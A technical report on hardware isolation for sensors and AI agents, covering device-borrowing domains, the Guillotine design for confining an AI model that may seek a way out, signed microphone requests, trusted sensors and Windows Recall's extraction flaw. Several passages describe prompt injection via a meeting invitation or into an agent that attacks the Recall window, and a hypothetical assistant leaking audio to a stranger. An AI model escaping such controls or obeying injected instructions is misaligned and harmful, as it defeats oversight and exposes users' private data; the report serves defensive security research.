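### How a program borrows a device

Suppose the banking app needs the keyboard and screen for one minute so that the user can log in. It requests them from the resource manager, which waits until both devices are free, resets their domains and assigns them to the app.

The handover takes place in a mailbox, a short hardware queue for messages. One end of the keyboard's mailbox connects permanently to the keyboard's domain. The other end has wires to several domains, and a switch inside the mailbox connects one of them at a time. The resource manager sets the switch to the banking app's domain and sets a time limit. It can also limit the number of messages.

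The app does not trust the resource manager, so it checks what it has received by reading the mailbox's status register, which shows which domain holds the mailbox and how much of the limit remains. Any other domain that reads the register gets a dummy value.

Next, the app has to rule out a keylogger in the keyboard's domain. The phone's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records fingerprints of loaded software, keeps a separate record for each domain. The bootloader adds the keyboard software's fingerprint when the domain starts. The keyboard software adds another entry when it handles its first request, so the record also shows whether anyone has used the domain since the reset. The app compares the record with the expected value, which the bank's server sends after checking the app's own attestation.

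During the minute that follows, the resource manager cannot take the devices back, and a circuit called the reset guard blocks any attempt to restart the domains involved. Malware therefore cannot take over the screen during the login and draw a fake login page. To show the user that the screen is genuine, the app displays a secret the user and the bank agreed on earlier. The secret serves the same purpose as SeCloak's LED and also relies on the user to notice when it is missing.

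When the app releases the mailbox or the limit runs out, the hardware erases any messages left in the queue and returns control to the resource manager, which can then reset the domains for the next program.

The network adapter and storage need extra protection. Attackers elsewhere on the internet can still send packets to the network adapter and watch its traffic, so the app must encrypt its messages, which the prototype did not yet do. Storage holds many programs' data, so after each reset the resource manager has to tell the storage software which partition the next program may use. This means the storage domain is no longer freshly reset when the program receives it. An attacker who takes over the domain can delete the program's data, though the program could protect the contents by encrypting them.

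A microphone domain of this kind would let the meeting assistant record for ten minutes while a compromised Android received no audio. SeCloak cannot do this. The hardware would also end the recording on time. But the guarantee that protects a banking app from interruption would also protect a misbehaving agent. If the assistant started sending the audio to a stranger after two minutes, the resource manager could not take the microphone away for another eight minutes.

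### The prototype and what it has to trust

Yao and colleagues built a prototype of the design on a development board that combines an Arm processor, which ran Linux, with programmable circuits. They used the circuits to make seven microcontrollers: two for security-critical programs, one for the resource manager, and one each for text input, text output, storage and a wired network. The board had no microphone, camera or Wi-Fi. All the domains shared a clock, and the seven microcontrollers shared a power supply, so the prototype lacked complete physical isolation. Yao and colleagues have published the code and an emulator that runs on an ordinary Linux computer.

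They compare designs by listing the components that must withstand an attacker's inputs for a program's secrets to stay safe:

| Design | Components that must withstand attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary operating system | The program, operating system and drivers, processor, memory, devices, internal connections, memory-protection hardware, root of trust |
| TrustZone | The program, secure-world software, processor, memory, secure devices, internal connections, memory-protection hardware, root of trust |
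| Yao and colleagues' design | The program, mailboxes, reset guard, switch for direct memory access, root of trust |

The root of trust includes the bootloader and the TPM. A program that must run at fixed times and keep data between runs, such as the automatic version of the insulin controller, also has to trust the resource manager and the storage domain.

The list for the new design is short partly because Yao and colleagues leave out components that no attacker can reach during a session, although these still have to work correctly. The usual definition of the TCB includes the microcontrollers and the drivers, with 7,217 lines of code for the network domain alone. Exclusive use makes a bug in that code much harder to exploit, but it would not protect against a backdoor that the supplier had built in.

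The trusted circuits are simple enough to verify formally. The mailbox, the reset guard, the memory-access switch and the read-only memory for the bootloaders took 1,630 lines of hardware description and 800 lines of Python. The team used an automated prover to check 20 properties, for instance that a domain loses a mailbox as soon as its limit reaches zero, and found and fixed an error in the handover logic. These circuits could therefore meet Anderson's third requirement, but the proofs do not cover the bootloader or the programs. The team also did not analyse whether their software library for security-critical programs leaks secrets through its timing.

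### Speed, energy and extra hardware

Ordinary programs ran almost as fast as on a conventional machine. Linux reached the same network speed, 943 megabits per second, because the network adapter could write directly to Linux's memory while Linux was using the adapter. A test that sorted numbers in 100 files took 3.86 seconds, compared with 3.84 on the conventional machine.

Security-critical programs were much slower because their data passed through the mailboxes and their microcontrollers ran at only 100 megahertz. They reached 0.567 megabits per second over the network, partly because the team had added a delay to work around a suspected bug in a supplier's network component. The team estimates that about ten times this speed is possible. The banking app took 2.38 seconds to start, obtain its devices, check them and show the login prompt. A security-critical program took 1.75 seconds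 to read a one-megabyte file, compute its fingerprint and send the result, compared with 0.23 seconds for a normal program on the Arm processor. It also used about three times the energy, an estimated 2.03 joules compared with 0.63, though a full Pixel 7 battery holds around 60,000 joules.

These times assume that the devices are free. If another program is using the network, the banking app has to wait for it to finish and then spend about four more seconds re-establishing the connection. Linux also lost access to the storage for 2.58 seconds when a security-critical program used it for one megabyte of reads and writes.

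For the meeting assistant, memory would be a bigger problem than speed. Uncompressed speech at 16,000 two-byte samples per second needs about 0.26 megabits per second, which even the prototype's network connection could carry. But ten minutes of it takes up 19 megabytes, and all the domains apart from Linux's shared 3.2 megabytes of memory, which is also too little for a typical speech-to-text model. Yao and colleagues suggest that programs with heavy computations could borrow an accelerator as they would any other device.

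The extra circuits would need about 166 million transistors, nearly all of them for memory. Apple's A15 phone chip has 15 billion, so the team estimates the added hardware at 1 to 2%. A real phone would probably need more, because it has many more devices than the prototype's four, and each requires its own microcontroller.

### Guillotine: isolating the model instead

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) use physical separation for the opposite purpose, to protect everything else from the program. They assume that the program, an AI model in a data centre, may study its surroundings for a way out. An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as the software it supervises, so a model could learn about the hypervisor through the shared caches.

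Guillotine therefore has two sets of cores. Model cores run the model's code, and hypervisor cores run the supervising software. Each set has its own caches and memory, and no wires lead from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. A hypervisor core, however, can pause a model core, read and change its registers and memory, clear its caches, run it one instruction at a time or cut its power. It can also lock the model core's memory settings so that the model cannot add or alter executable code.

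The model cannot operate any device directly, not even the graphics processors that do most of its computation. To use one, it writes a request into memory that both sets of cores can reach and sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core. The hypervisor examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the device itself. It then puts the result in the shared memory and interrupts the model core. The hypervisor grants a separate port for each device the model may use, and can record everything that passes through each port. The interrupt hardware limits how often the model can interrupt the hypervisor, to avoid overwhelming it.

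This design provides complete mediation through its wiring, since the model has no other route to a device. A hypervisor core could also stop a misbehaving assistant in the middle of its ten minutes, which OctopOS does not allow. However, something still has to judge which requests are reasonable. Mickens and colleagues assign the search for misbehaviour to a detector, which they treat as a black box and which is part of the trusted computing base.

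Guillotine is only a design. The workshop article presents no prototype or measurements, and the Berkman Klein Center (2025), which Mickens directs, describes it as a proposal. Some of its parts have precedents. Apple's chips already lock executable memory in a similar way, and seL4 has the kind of formal proof that Mickens and colleagues recommend for their hypervisor. But their work does not show how much slower a model would run if every request to a graphics processor went through another core.

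### Coprocessor or protected mode

Many phones already contain both a protected mode and a separate security processor. On Android, the TEE is usually a mode of the main processor, and more expensive phones add a secure element, which apps use through a service called StrongBox. For StrongBox, the Android Open Source Project requires a separate CPU, secure storage, tamper-resistant packaging and resistance to side channels, among other things.

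Commercial coprocessors still share some hardware with the rest of the device. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* explains that the enclave has its own processor to prevent leaks through a shared core. Its working memory, however, is a region of the device's ordinary memory chips. The hardware encrypts this region and checks it for tampering. In the A11 to A13 chips, the neural engine for face recognition was also part of the Secure Enclave. Since the A14, it has been a secure mode of the main neural engine, and a controller resets the engine's state whenever it switches modes. This presumably saves space on the chip, but the protection now depends on the reset being complete.

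Secure elements can be far slower than the TEE or ordinary software. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2026) reports that encrypting one mebibyte (about a million bytes) on a Pixel 8 took 15.43 seconds in the secure element, 0.42 in the TEE and 0.02 in ordinary software. At those rates, the ten-minute recording would take nearly five minutes in the secure element and roughly ten seconds in the TEE. An app can instead have the secure element encrypt only a short key, then use that key to encrypt the audio on the main processor. This is fast, but it exposes both the key and the audio to a compromised kernel.

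Blessing and colleagues suggest that communication between the two processors may be one cause of the delay. A designer can make a separate processor less slow by giving it a faster core and a wider connection, but both cost money. Blessing and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of iPhones and 45% of Android devices had a secure element in 2023, and they found none in the Galaxy A15, Galaxy A35 or Xiaomi 13. TEEs are more common than secure elements on Android.

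An advantage of a protected mode is that the manufacturer can patch the software that enforces the boundary. A leak through a shared cache is harder to repair because it comes from the processor itself. In Yao and colleagues' design, hardware enforces the boundary, so a mistake like the one they found in the handover logic would require a new chip if it surfaced after the phone went on sale. Apple's coprocessor receives its operating system from the main processor at every start, so Apple can update the operating system, but the boot code that checks its signature is permanent.

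The signature check also gives Apple control over what runs in the enclave. Android manufacturers have similar control over TrustZone's secure world, where, according to Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues (2026), manufacturers install a fixed set of trusted applications. Manufacturers have good reason to exclude outsiders' code, because secure-world software can reach Android's memory. *Aster* (2024) points out that software in the protected world that Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture provides for virtual machines can reach it too. In Yao and colleagues' design, a security-critical program has no connection to Android's memory, so a manufacturer could let outside developers use the protected processors at much less risk. The phone's owner would still have to trust the company that makes the boot code and certifies the attestation.

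Neither approach establishes who is making a request to the protected software. Blessing and colleagues note that an attacker with root access cannot copy a key out of the secure element or the TEE but can still use it on the phone. An app can reduce this risk by requiring the user to authenticate before each use of a key, but only about 16% of the hardware-backed keys in their survey of Android apps had any such requirement. A secure element may have no direct channel to the TEE where the user authenticates, so the Android Open Source Project has the two share a secret in advance. They derive a fresh key from this secret at each start, which lets the secure element verify that the user authenticated.

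## Authenticating a request and releasing a sensor reading

A mediator that controls the microphone must identify the program requesting it and deliver the audio to that program through an operating system that may be hostile. No published system seems to do both for AI agents while using a small coprocessor to decide which agent may use which sensor. Forough and colleagues expect on-device assistants to run on TrustZone hardware far more often than in confidential virtual machines, but the TrustZone work they surveyed mostly protects a model's computations and does not demonstrate a complete agent with tools.

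The closest designs protect online accounts. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a separate program keeps keys in secure hardware and uses them to sign an agent's requests to web services. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) puts five layers of checks between an agent and the hardware that holds its signing keys. Research on trusted sensors supplies most of the other parts, but it generally assumes that the program asking for a reading is ordinary software rather than an AI agent.

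### Signed readings and sealed secrets

The first designs for trusted sensors were meant to stop phone users from falsifying readings. Saroiu and Wolman (2010), in *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message*, pointed out that users can easily fake a location or alter a photo, which discourages people from building services that rely on genuine readings. They proposed signing the readings with a TPM, either from isolated software on the phone or inside the sensor itself.

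*Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (Liu, Saroiu and colleagues, 2012) argues that a signature on the reading alone proves too little. Some GPS receivers have a simulated mode that produces made-up positions, and the phone would sign those too. The paper's sensor attestation therefore covers the reading, the software that produced it and the sensor's settings, such as a camera's resolution, flash and exposure. But any later change, even cropping a photo, invalidates the signature, so a program that crops photos needs protection as well.

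Liu and colleagues also introduced sensor sealing, which encrypts a secret and ties it to a condition on a sensor reading. To unseal the secret, protected software takes a new reading and decrypts only if the reading meets the condition. Their example application opens a storage partition only when a trusted GPS receiver shows that the laptop is on company premises. A meeting assistant could lock its transcripts this way. Developers write the conditions in Python, which is flexible but presumably adds a Python interpreter to the trusted computing base. The prototypes, one for x86 and one for Arm, supported only GPS.

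*A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) describes how a very small device can prove that a particular program ran from start to finish and produced a particular output. Its example is a fire sensor that reports to a remote safety authority. Malware on the sensor cannot fake a temperature reading, because it cannot produce the proof without running the genuine measuring program.

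### Encrypted channels past the operating system

Attestation lets the recipient detect changes to a reading but doesn't stop the operating system from accessing it. *SGXIO* (Weiser and Werner, 2017) addresses this problem for Intel's SGX, which protects part of an application's memory from the kernel but offers no general protected route between that memory and a device such as a keyboard.

SGXIO puts a small trusted hypervisor beneath the operating system. The hypervisor assigns each protected device to one driver, which runs outside the operating system, and blocks all other access to the device. The driver and the application encrypt their messages to each other, so the operating system carries the messages but cannot read them. Malware could try to run a genuine enclave in a fake environment, so SGXIO can attest the hypervisor and the path it has set up.

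*Fortress* (Yuhala, Ménétrey et al., 2023) uses TrustZone to protect audio on connected devices, such as those in smart homes. The paper cites a 2019 leak of more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings, some of which users had started by accident. When a Fortress device starts up, its firmware blocks Linux from accessing the microphone's registers and audio buffers. The driver's audio-handling code runs in the secure world, while Linux still handles harmless tasks such as power management. A trusted application then encrypts or filters the audio before Linux sends it over the network.

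On an Nvidia development board, reading a device register took about 26 clock cycles in either the secure or the normal world. But copying data from the secure kernel to the trusted application took on average 113 times as long as the equivalent copy in Linux, because it required extra checks and intermediate copies. Yuhala and colleagues divided the driver by hand, placing about 67% of its code in the secure world, and warn that doing this for larger drivers is error-prone.

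SGXIO and Fortress still depend on driver software and correctly configured access controls. In 2026, Bosch disclosed that its sensor software could read and corrupt memory when it received a malformed response from a fake or compromised sensor. An earlier flaw in Qualcomm's secure world let one trusted application read from a sensor interface that another had opened. Insecure settings on some NXP i.MX chips, the family used in SeCloak's prototype, let ordinary software bypass TrustZone's memory protection.

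### SensorGuard-RV: no driver in the path

In *SensorGuard-RV*, Noori and Shepherd (2026) cite these flaws as a reason to move the whole path into fixed circuits. Their design is for small devices with RISC-V processors, which use an open instruction set that designers can extend. The prototype combines one such processor with an accelerometer, which measures motion.

When the device starts, trusted firmware sets the accelerometer's range and sampling rate. It then sets a one-way switch that gives a dedicated controller sole access to the sensor until the next reset. The switch also stops the sensor's replies from reaching the processor's ordinary interface. Otherwise, software could intercept the raw reading while the controller was encrypting it.

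For each reading, the controller fetches four bytes and encrypts them with a key that no software can access. It attaches a sequence number and a 16-byte tag, which works like a signature but uses the shared secret key. The packet can then pass through untrusted memory. A new processor instruction recomputes the tag. If the tag matches and the sequence number is higher than the last one accepted, the instruction puts the decrypted reading in a register. The encryption also depends on a random value that the hardware draws when the controller takes over the sensor, so packets recorded before a reset no longer work.

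A reading took 5,191 clock cycles, or 52 microseconds, to reach the register. Fetching the data from the sensor took 4,901 of these cycles, while encryption and decryption took 30. The protected path handled 19,015 readings per second, 5% more than ordinary software, probably because the fixed controller does not wait for a program to fetch each byte. The accelerometer produced only 100 new measurements per second, so the 19,015 figure describes the capacity of the path.

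The circuits are a greater burden on such a small device. The system needed 2.6 times as many logic blocks as the processor alone, and nearly all the extra blocks were for encryption. Estimated power use rose from 118 to 368 milliwatts, though Noori and Shepherd did not measure it on the board. They also did not formally verify the design.

SensorGuard-RV protects the reading only as far as the register. It does not isolate or attest the program that uses the reading, and it trusts all code running at the processor's highest privilege level. The prototype handles one sensor and a fixed four-byte format, and changing the sensor's settings requires a reset. It could protect the microphone's samples on their way to a mediator, but it has no mechanism for choosing which agent should get them.

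### The ten-minute meeting as a worked example

The following protocol illustrates how these techniques could fit together. The phone's microphone connects only to a coprocessor, which runs the mediator. The assistant and the speech-to-text program run in protected areas of the main processor, and each holds a private key that the operating system cannot use. All messages between them pass through the operating system.

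To record the meeting, the assistant first asks the mediator for a fresh random number. It then signs a request with five fields:

| Field | Value for the meeting | What the operating system could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The assistant's public key and software fingerprint | Send a request from any program |
| Sensor | Microphone | Turn the request into one for the camera |
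| Duration | 600 seconds | Extend the recording |
| Recipient | The speech-to-text program's public key | Have the audio encrypted for itself |
| Random number | 16 bytes that the mediator has just issued | Send the same request again tomorrow |

With typical key sizes, the signed request takes up less than 200 bytes.

The mediator checks the signature against the assistant's registered key. If the operating system has changed "ten minutes" to "ten hours", the check fails. The mediator then confirms that it issued the random number and marks it as used, so that a replayed request also fails. It has to do both in one indivisible step, or the operating system could submit many copies at once and have several accepted. Wu and colleagues tested this kind of race on single-use permissions for money transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one permission produced exactly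 one transfer.

The operating system can also hold the request back until the user is having a private conversation. The mediator can limit the delay by making the random number expire after, say, five seconds on the mediator's clock. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026), which protects small neural networks on connected devices, puts a counter in each signed request, and its board rejected replays. But a counter shows only that a request is newer than the last one accepted, so a request that an attacker delays for a week would still be valid if no later one had arrived.

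The operating system can pose as the assistant if it can use the signing key. *Agent Authenticator* ranks systems by who can use the key. Its second-highest level keeps the key in secure hardware but leaves the agent's software exposed, so a hostile kernel could still use the key. The highest level also isolates the agent's code, as the example assumes.

The mediator then decides whether its policy allows the request. Its rules might let this assistant use the microphone for up to fifteen minutes at a time, with the audio going only to the phone's own speech-to-text program. The mediator could also require the user's approval on a protected display. *VirtSense* (Liu and Srivastava, 2018) reports preliminary results for a TrustZone system that gives each application its own virtual version of a sensor and enforces access rules in an untrusted environment.

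An attacker in the operating system cannot edit rules that the mediator keeps in its own storage. If the rules are in the phone's ordinary storage, even encrypted, the operating system can restore an older, more permissive copy unless the mediator keeps the latest version number in its own storage. The operating system can also get around a rule that relies on outside information by falsifying that information. For example, a rule that allows recording only during scheduled meetings fails if the kernel can add a meeting to the calendar.

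If the mediator allows the request, it sets up a temporary session key with the speech-to-text program and starts the microphone. It encrypts the audio in numbered packets, which the operating system delivers. After 600 seconds on its own clock, it stops the microphone and deletes its copy of the key. This cuts off new audio, but the mediator can't erase what the program has already received.

The operating system cannot read or alter the packets, but it can drop or delay them. Dropping a packet that contains the word "not" could reverse the meaning of a decision in the transcript, so the speech-to-text program should treat a gap in the packet numbering as an error. SensorGuard-RV's decryption circuit rejects old packets but allows gaps, so software must detect them. The packet numbers show the order of the readings but not their age. Noori and Shepherd leave a limit on late readings for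 future work.

Finally, the mediator logs the five fields, its decision and the actual start and stop times. *Ditio*, an auditing system for phones and connected devices, keeps a similar log for ordinary drivers. Its hypervisor records every access to the registers of selected sensors, and TrustZone seals the log so that an auditor can later compare it with a policy. A hostile operating system may still delete a log from the phone's storage or block its upload. If the mediator numbers and signs the entries, an auditor can spot missing entries in the middle. To detect missing entries at the end, the auditor also needs the latest number from the mediator.

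The operating system can refuse to pass on a message at any step. SGXIO, Fortress and VECODI all exclude denial of service from their threat models, and SensorGuard-RV does not stop an attacker from withholding readings or resetting the system. For the meeting, this means a missing recording, which is usually better than a leaked one. For a fire alarm, a missing reading could be as dangerous as a false one, so the receiver would have to treat it as a warning.

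### What the signature identifies

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the assistant's key made the request, and attestation can tie that key to particular software. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that an agent with valid software credentials can still be running a compromised model. Attested hardware can close that gap, but an organisation still has to verify separately which tools and data the agent is authorised to use.

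When a small program with one job requests a sensor reading, knowing which program it is comes close to knowing what the reading is for. *Privacy-from-Birth* (2022) describes VERSA, a design in which a program can read a sensor only with a token from the device's controller that is specific to that program and valid for one run. The design relies on the controller to authorise only code that works correctly. This is realistic for a thermostat, for example, because someone can read its code and confirm that it only compares the temperature with a set value.

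A language model's fingerprint is the same whether it is recording a meeting for its user or following an instruction planted in an invitation. A hostile operating system that controls the assistant's input can therefore start the genuine assistant and pass it a fake request from the user. The assistant can then sign a valid request for the microphone, so the operating system doesn't need to forge its signature.

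*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* solves part of this problem by cryptographically binding the user's exact prompt to the session before the agent reads anything from outside, so planted text can no longer replace the prompt. In the meeting example, the prompt still needs a trusted path from the user to the protected software, and something still has to judge whether a ten-minute recording is a reasonable way to carry out "take notes in my three o'clock". A signature check cannot make that judgement because it requires interpreting language.

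### How much data the coprocessor can carry

The meeting's speech, at 16,000 two-byte samples per second, comes to 32 kB/s.

Uncompressed 1080p video has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels per frame. At 1.5 bytes per pixel and 30 frames per second, it produces

1,920 × 1,080 × 1.5 × 30 = 93,312,000 bytes per second, or about 93 MB/s.

The video therefore carries more than 2,900 times as much data as the speech. A coprocessor running at 100 megahertz would have 3,125 clock cycles to read, encrypt and pass on each byte of the speech, but only about one for each byte of the video.

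On small hardware, SensorGuard-RV can carry 19,015 four-byte readings per second, or about 76 kB/s, more than twice what the speech requires. With two audio samples in each reading, the microphone would need 8,000 readings per second, which would take up about 42% of the prototype's processor time. A real microphone would also need a queue, because samples keep arriving and the prototype can hold only one packet at a time.

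The path would have to be over 1,200 times as fast to carry the video. Memory is also a problem because one frame is about 3.1 megabytes, roughly 47 times the 64 kilobytes of secure-world memory on the board that Kiri and colleagues used.

A small coprocessor can still control the camera without carrying the video. For example, it can open the camera's data connection for an approved request and close it when the allowed time ends. The video goes straight to the main processor, so the operating system can read it unless another mechanism protects the memory where it arrives.

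The other option is for the coprocessor to check the request and then give a session key to an encryption circuit next to the camera, which encrypts the video. The coprocessor then processes only the request, which is less than 200 bytes, and a key of perhaps 16 bytes. But the circuit has to keep up with the camera. SensorGuard-RV's encryption engine takes 15 cycles for a four-byte message, which would be about 27 MB/s at 100 MHz. The rate would be higher for longer messages, because much of the work goes into starting and finishing each one. Compressing the video first would leave less data to encrypt, but the compression hardware would then have access to the raw picture and become part of the trusted computing base.

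### Releasing an answer in place of the recording

The requesting program often does not need the raw reading. Kiri and colleagues built a small image classifier that takes a camera image and returns only a label for what it shows. The board signs the label together with details of the program, the model and the request. The recipient can then check, without seeing the image, that this classifier produced the label from the device's own input.

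Such a program might contain bugs, so VECODI runs it outside the secure world, in a part of ordinary memory that the secure world locks against all other software until the program finishes. This kept the secure-world code to 1,523 lines, compared with 34,865 for a version with the classifier inside. Each classification took 1.16 seconds, plus 0.23 seconds for the signature. The processor has a single core and ignores interrupts while the classifier runs, so it can do nothing else in that time.

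Fortress could reduce speech to a fixed set of commands, such as "lights off", and send only the command to the cloud. Yuhala and colleagues describe this use but tested only encryption. A fixed set would suit a meeting less well, because the meeting's decisions cannot be listed in advance. The mediator's protected area could instead release a transcript of the audio. At 150 words per minute, ten minutes of speech takes up about 9 kilobytes as text and 19 megabytes as a recording. The transcript leaves out people's voices and background noise, but it still contains everything confidential that anyone said.

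*An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a sensor, such as one at a door, confirms to a person's own identity service that it has just recognised them. The service can then send the door only the information it needs, such as confirmation that the person is above a certain age, and keep the date of birth private.

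Repeated questions can undo some of this protection. If an app checks whether the user is within 100 metres of enough different points, it can work out the exact location. Liu and colleagues used differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer and measures how much privacy the user loses. Their noisy location answers still carried a valid attestation. The privacy losses add up over many questions, so the mediator also has to limit how many it answers. VECODI already enforces such a limit, though its purpose is to stop people from reconstructing the model from its answers.

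Releasing an answer instead of the raw reading also requires the recipient to trust the program that computed it. Someone who receives a transcript without the recording can't listen again if a sentence looks wrong, so they have to trust the speech-to-text model. Attestation shows which model ran, but not whether the transcript is accurate.

### Authentic readings and true readings

A reading is authentic if the sensor produced it and nobody altered it afterwards, and true if it also matches what was happening in the world. Liu and colleagues give the example of someone holding a lighter next to a thermometer. The thermometer correctly measures the hot air around it, and the phone signs the result, but the room is not hot.

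In the meeting, someone could play a recording of the manager's voice approving a budget. The microphone would pick it up, the mediator would encrypt it, and every signature would be valid, but the transcript would contain a decision the manager never made. SensorGuard-RV explicitly excludes manipulation of whatever the sensor measures, and Mayrhofer and colleagues assume that their sensors can usually recognise a fake face or fingerprint.

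Comparing readings from several sensors can help. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, describes methods that combine several measurements of the same quantity and limit the influence of any that an attacker controls. For instance, a phone could compare its GPS position with the position estimated from nearby Wi-Fi networks. These methods work only if enough of the measurements are trustworthy. A second microphone would not help in the meeting, because it would pick up the same loudspeaker.

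The sensor itself may also give false readings. *From bits to atoms* points out that a hardware root of trust does not show that a chip is free of malicious circuits added during design or manufacture. Even an accurate recording of a conversation can cause harm if someone in the room speaks an instruction meant for the assistant.

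## Windows Recall: releasing stored personal data to an AI feature

A single release of stored data can reveal far more than ten minutes of microphone access. Recall, a feature of Windows 11, takes a screenshot every few seconds, which Microsoft calls a snapshot, and lets the user search the collection in ordinary words, such as "red barn". AI models on the computer analyse the snapshots, so Recall runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a fast processor for neural networks. GeekWire (2026) reported in April that under 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall.

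### The 2024 preview and the redesign

The first preview, in mid-2024, kept the text from the screenshots in an ordinary database file. Microsoft had not encrypted it, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Details How it Made Windows 11's Recall Feature More Secure*. Willison (2024) warned that malware could get a huge amount of valuable information from one file. He quoted the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who had run off-the-shelf data-stealing malware on a machine with Recall. Microsoft's security software detected the malware but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the malware had stolen the Recall data. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released TotalRecall, a tool that extracted the database's contents.

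Microsoft put Recall on hold in June 2024. Its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* promised "just in time" decryption, which would keep snapshots encrypted until the user signed in to see them. The redesigned version reached Copilot+ PCs in April 2025 and is off until the user turns it on.

The redesign also has a filter meant to keep passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers out of the snapshots. gHacks' *The revised Recall on Windows 11 is still recording information* (2024) describes a test of a preview of this version. The filter skipped the card details at two online shops but missed card numbers the tester typed into a home-made web form. Chipp.in describes another test in which Recall skipped most sensitive screens, but the tester got it to save some with a little trickery. The store will therefore contain some secrets, and their safety depends on how Recall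 releases them.

### From a sign-in to a decrypted snapshot

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes a new design in which all decryption and searching happen inside a hypervisor-protected enclave that even the Windows kernel cannot read.

Recall encrypts each snapshot with a separate key. It also converts the images and text into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for similar content, so that a search for "red barn" can find a photograph with no words in it. Vectors can reveal private information, so Recall encrypts them too.

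The enclave protects the keys, and Recall seals them with a further key derived from the computer's TPM. The keys are also tied to one Windows user's identity. A thief who copies the encrypted files to another machine cannot open them, and neither can another user of the same machine. The computer cannot release the keys unless it has started securely.

A search then goes through these steps:

1. The user signs in through Windows Hello with a face or fingerprint. After the initial set-up, a PIN also works, so that a broken sensor does not lock the user out.
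2. The enclave searches the vectors and briefly decrypts the data it needs.
3. The Snapshot Service, a background program outside the enclave, receives the results.
4. The Recall window, also outside the enclave, displays them.
5. After a time limit, the authorisation expires and the user has to sign in again.

The enclave also limits repeated and simultaneous requests, using counters that software cannot turn back. Microsoft does not say how long the time limit is or how many requests the enclave allows. Changing Recall's security settings also requires the user's authorisation, and if Recall detects tampering, it returns to secure defaults.

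These measures protect the archive well while nobody is using it, but decrypted data has to leave the enclave during a search. Microsoft runs the Snapshot Service as a protected process, a type of Windows program whose memory ordinary programs cannot read. The Windows kernel enforces that rule, so an attacker who controls the kernel can bypass it. Microsoft describes the Recall window as "untrusted".

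In the microphone example, the request named a recipient, and the mediator encrypted the audio for that recipient alone. In Recall, a Windows Hello sign-in identifies the person at the computer and opens a time-limited session. Microsoft's description of Recall's design includes no comparable step that verifies the program displaying the snapshots and encrypts the snapshots for that program.

### What researchers found outside the enclave

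Organisations were wary of the redesigned Recall from the start. In April 2025, the University of Pennsylvania's information security office strongly urged its Windows administrators to disable it, citing "substantial and unacceptable" security, legal and privacy problems.

A year later, Hagenah published a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, he showed that once the user has signed in to Recall, malware running under the same Windows account can obtain decrypted screenshots, the text recognised in them and details such as the time. The malware needs no administrator rights. Hagenah did not break the encryption, and he called the enclave "rock solid", but PC Gamer quotes him as saying that "the trust boundary ends too early". The weakness is in the program that draws Recall's timeline, which lacks protection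 against other programs that the same user runs.

Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) explains that malware can make the genuine Windows sign-in prompt appear without waiting for the user to open Recall. The user's face or fingerprint then proves that the right person is present, but not that they wanted to search the archive.

Hagenah says that his tool can extract everything Recall has captured, which is much worse than someone looking over the user's shoulder. At one snapshot every five seconds, Recall would capture up to 5,760 snapshots in eight hours and 115,200 in twenty eight-hour days. When a user opens a session to find one snapshot, a program can request many others. Since each snapshot has its own key, Microsoft could in principle require a separate approval for each one, but few people would put up with that while scrolling through a timeline.

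Hagenah reported his findings to Microsoft on March 6, 2026, with source code. Microsoft closed the case on April 3 and replied that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". According to Tech Brew, the reasoning is that Windows deliberately lets a user's programs interact with one another, and antivirus software relies on this.

Microsoft and Hagenah seem to agree on what happens but disagree about whether Recall should prevent it. Microsoft said in 2024 that processes outside the enclave never directly receive access to snapshots or keys. This is true in a narrow sense, because the Recall window gets only what the enclave returns, but that includes the decrypted snapshots. Microsoft also said that the time limit restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with a user's sign-in. The limit does stop malware from regaining access a day later without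 a new sign-in, but if Hagenah is right about full extraction, malware could take everything Recall has stored in one session.

Microsoft's position has some merit, because malware running under the user's account can usually read that user's documents anyway and can often record the screen from the moment it arrives. But Recall also exposes what was on the screen before the malware arrived, including messages and web pages that the user never saved. The user can reduce this exposure by excluding apps and websites or by keeping snapshots for a shorter time.

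Two of Hagenah's other findings are harder to explain as part of the design. He reported that a standard user account could delete Recall data without authentication, which might hamper an investigation after a break-in, and that he could extract screenshots and read some metadata without a Windows Hello sign-in. GeekWire says he has withheld the details of some flaws until Microsoft fixes them, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious those flaws are. A daily.dev summary of press coverage says Beaumont has independently confirmed the main finding, about data after its release.

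### Moving the point of release

A stronger enclave would not have stopped Hagenah's tool, because the data had already left it. The program that receives the decrypted snapshots determines who else can read them:

| Where the decrypted snapshot goes | Malware under the same user account | Attacker who controls the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Can read it | Can read it |
| Protected process | Normally cannot read it | Can read it |
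| Enclave with its own trusted path to the screen | Cannot read it | Cannot read it |

The table assumes that each mechanism works as intended. Running the Recall window as a protected process would be the smallest change, and Windows already runs the Snapshot Service this way. However, this change might interfere with programs that have good reasons to read other windows, such as screen readers for blind users. The third arrangement would require the enclave to control part of the display, as the secure kernel does in SeCloak, and would make the display driver part of the trusted computing base.

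An AI agent can use a snapshot without displaying it on a screen. If the meeting assistant needed last week's budget slide, the enclave could encrypt that snapshot for a protected area where the assistant runs. The enclave could also search the snapshots itself and return only the budget figure, which would leave much less for malware to steal. But many agents run as ordinary programs under the user's account and can execute commands. Such an agent has the same rights as the malware in Hagenah's demonstration, so an injected instruction could make it attack the Recall window.

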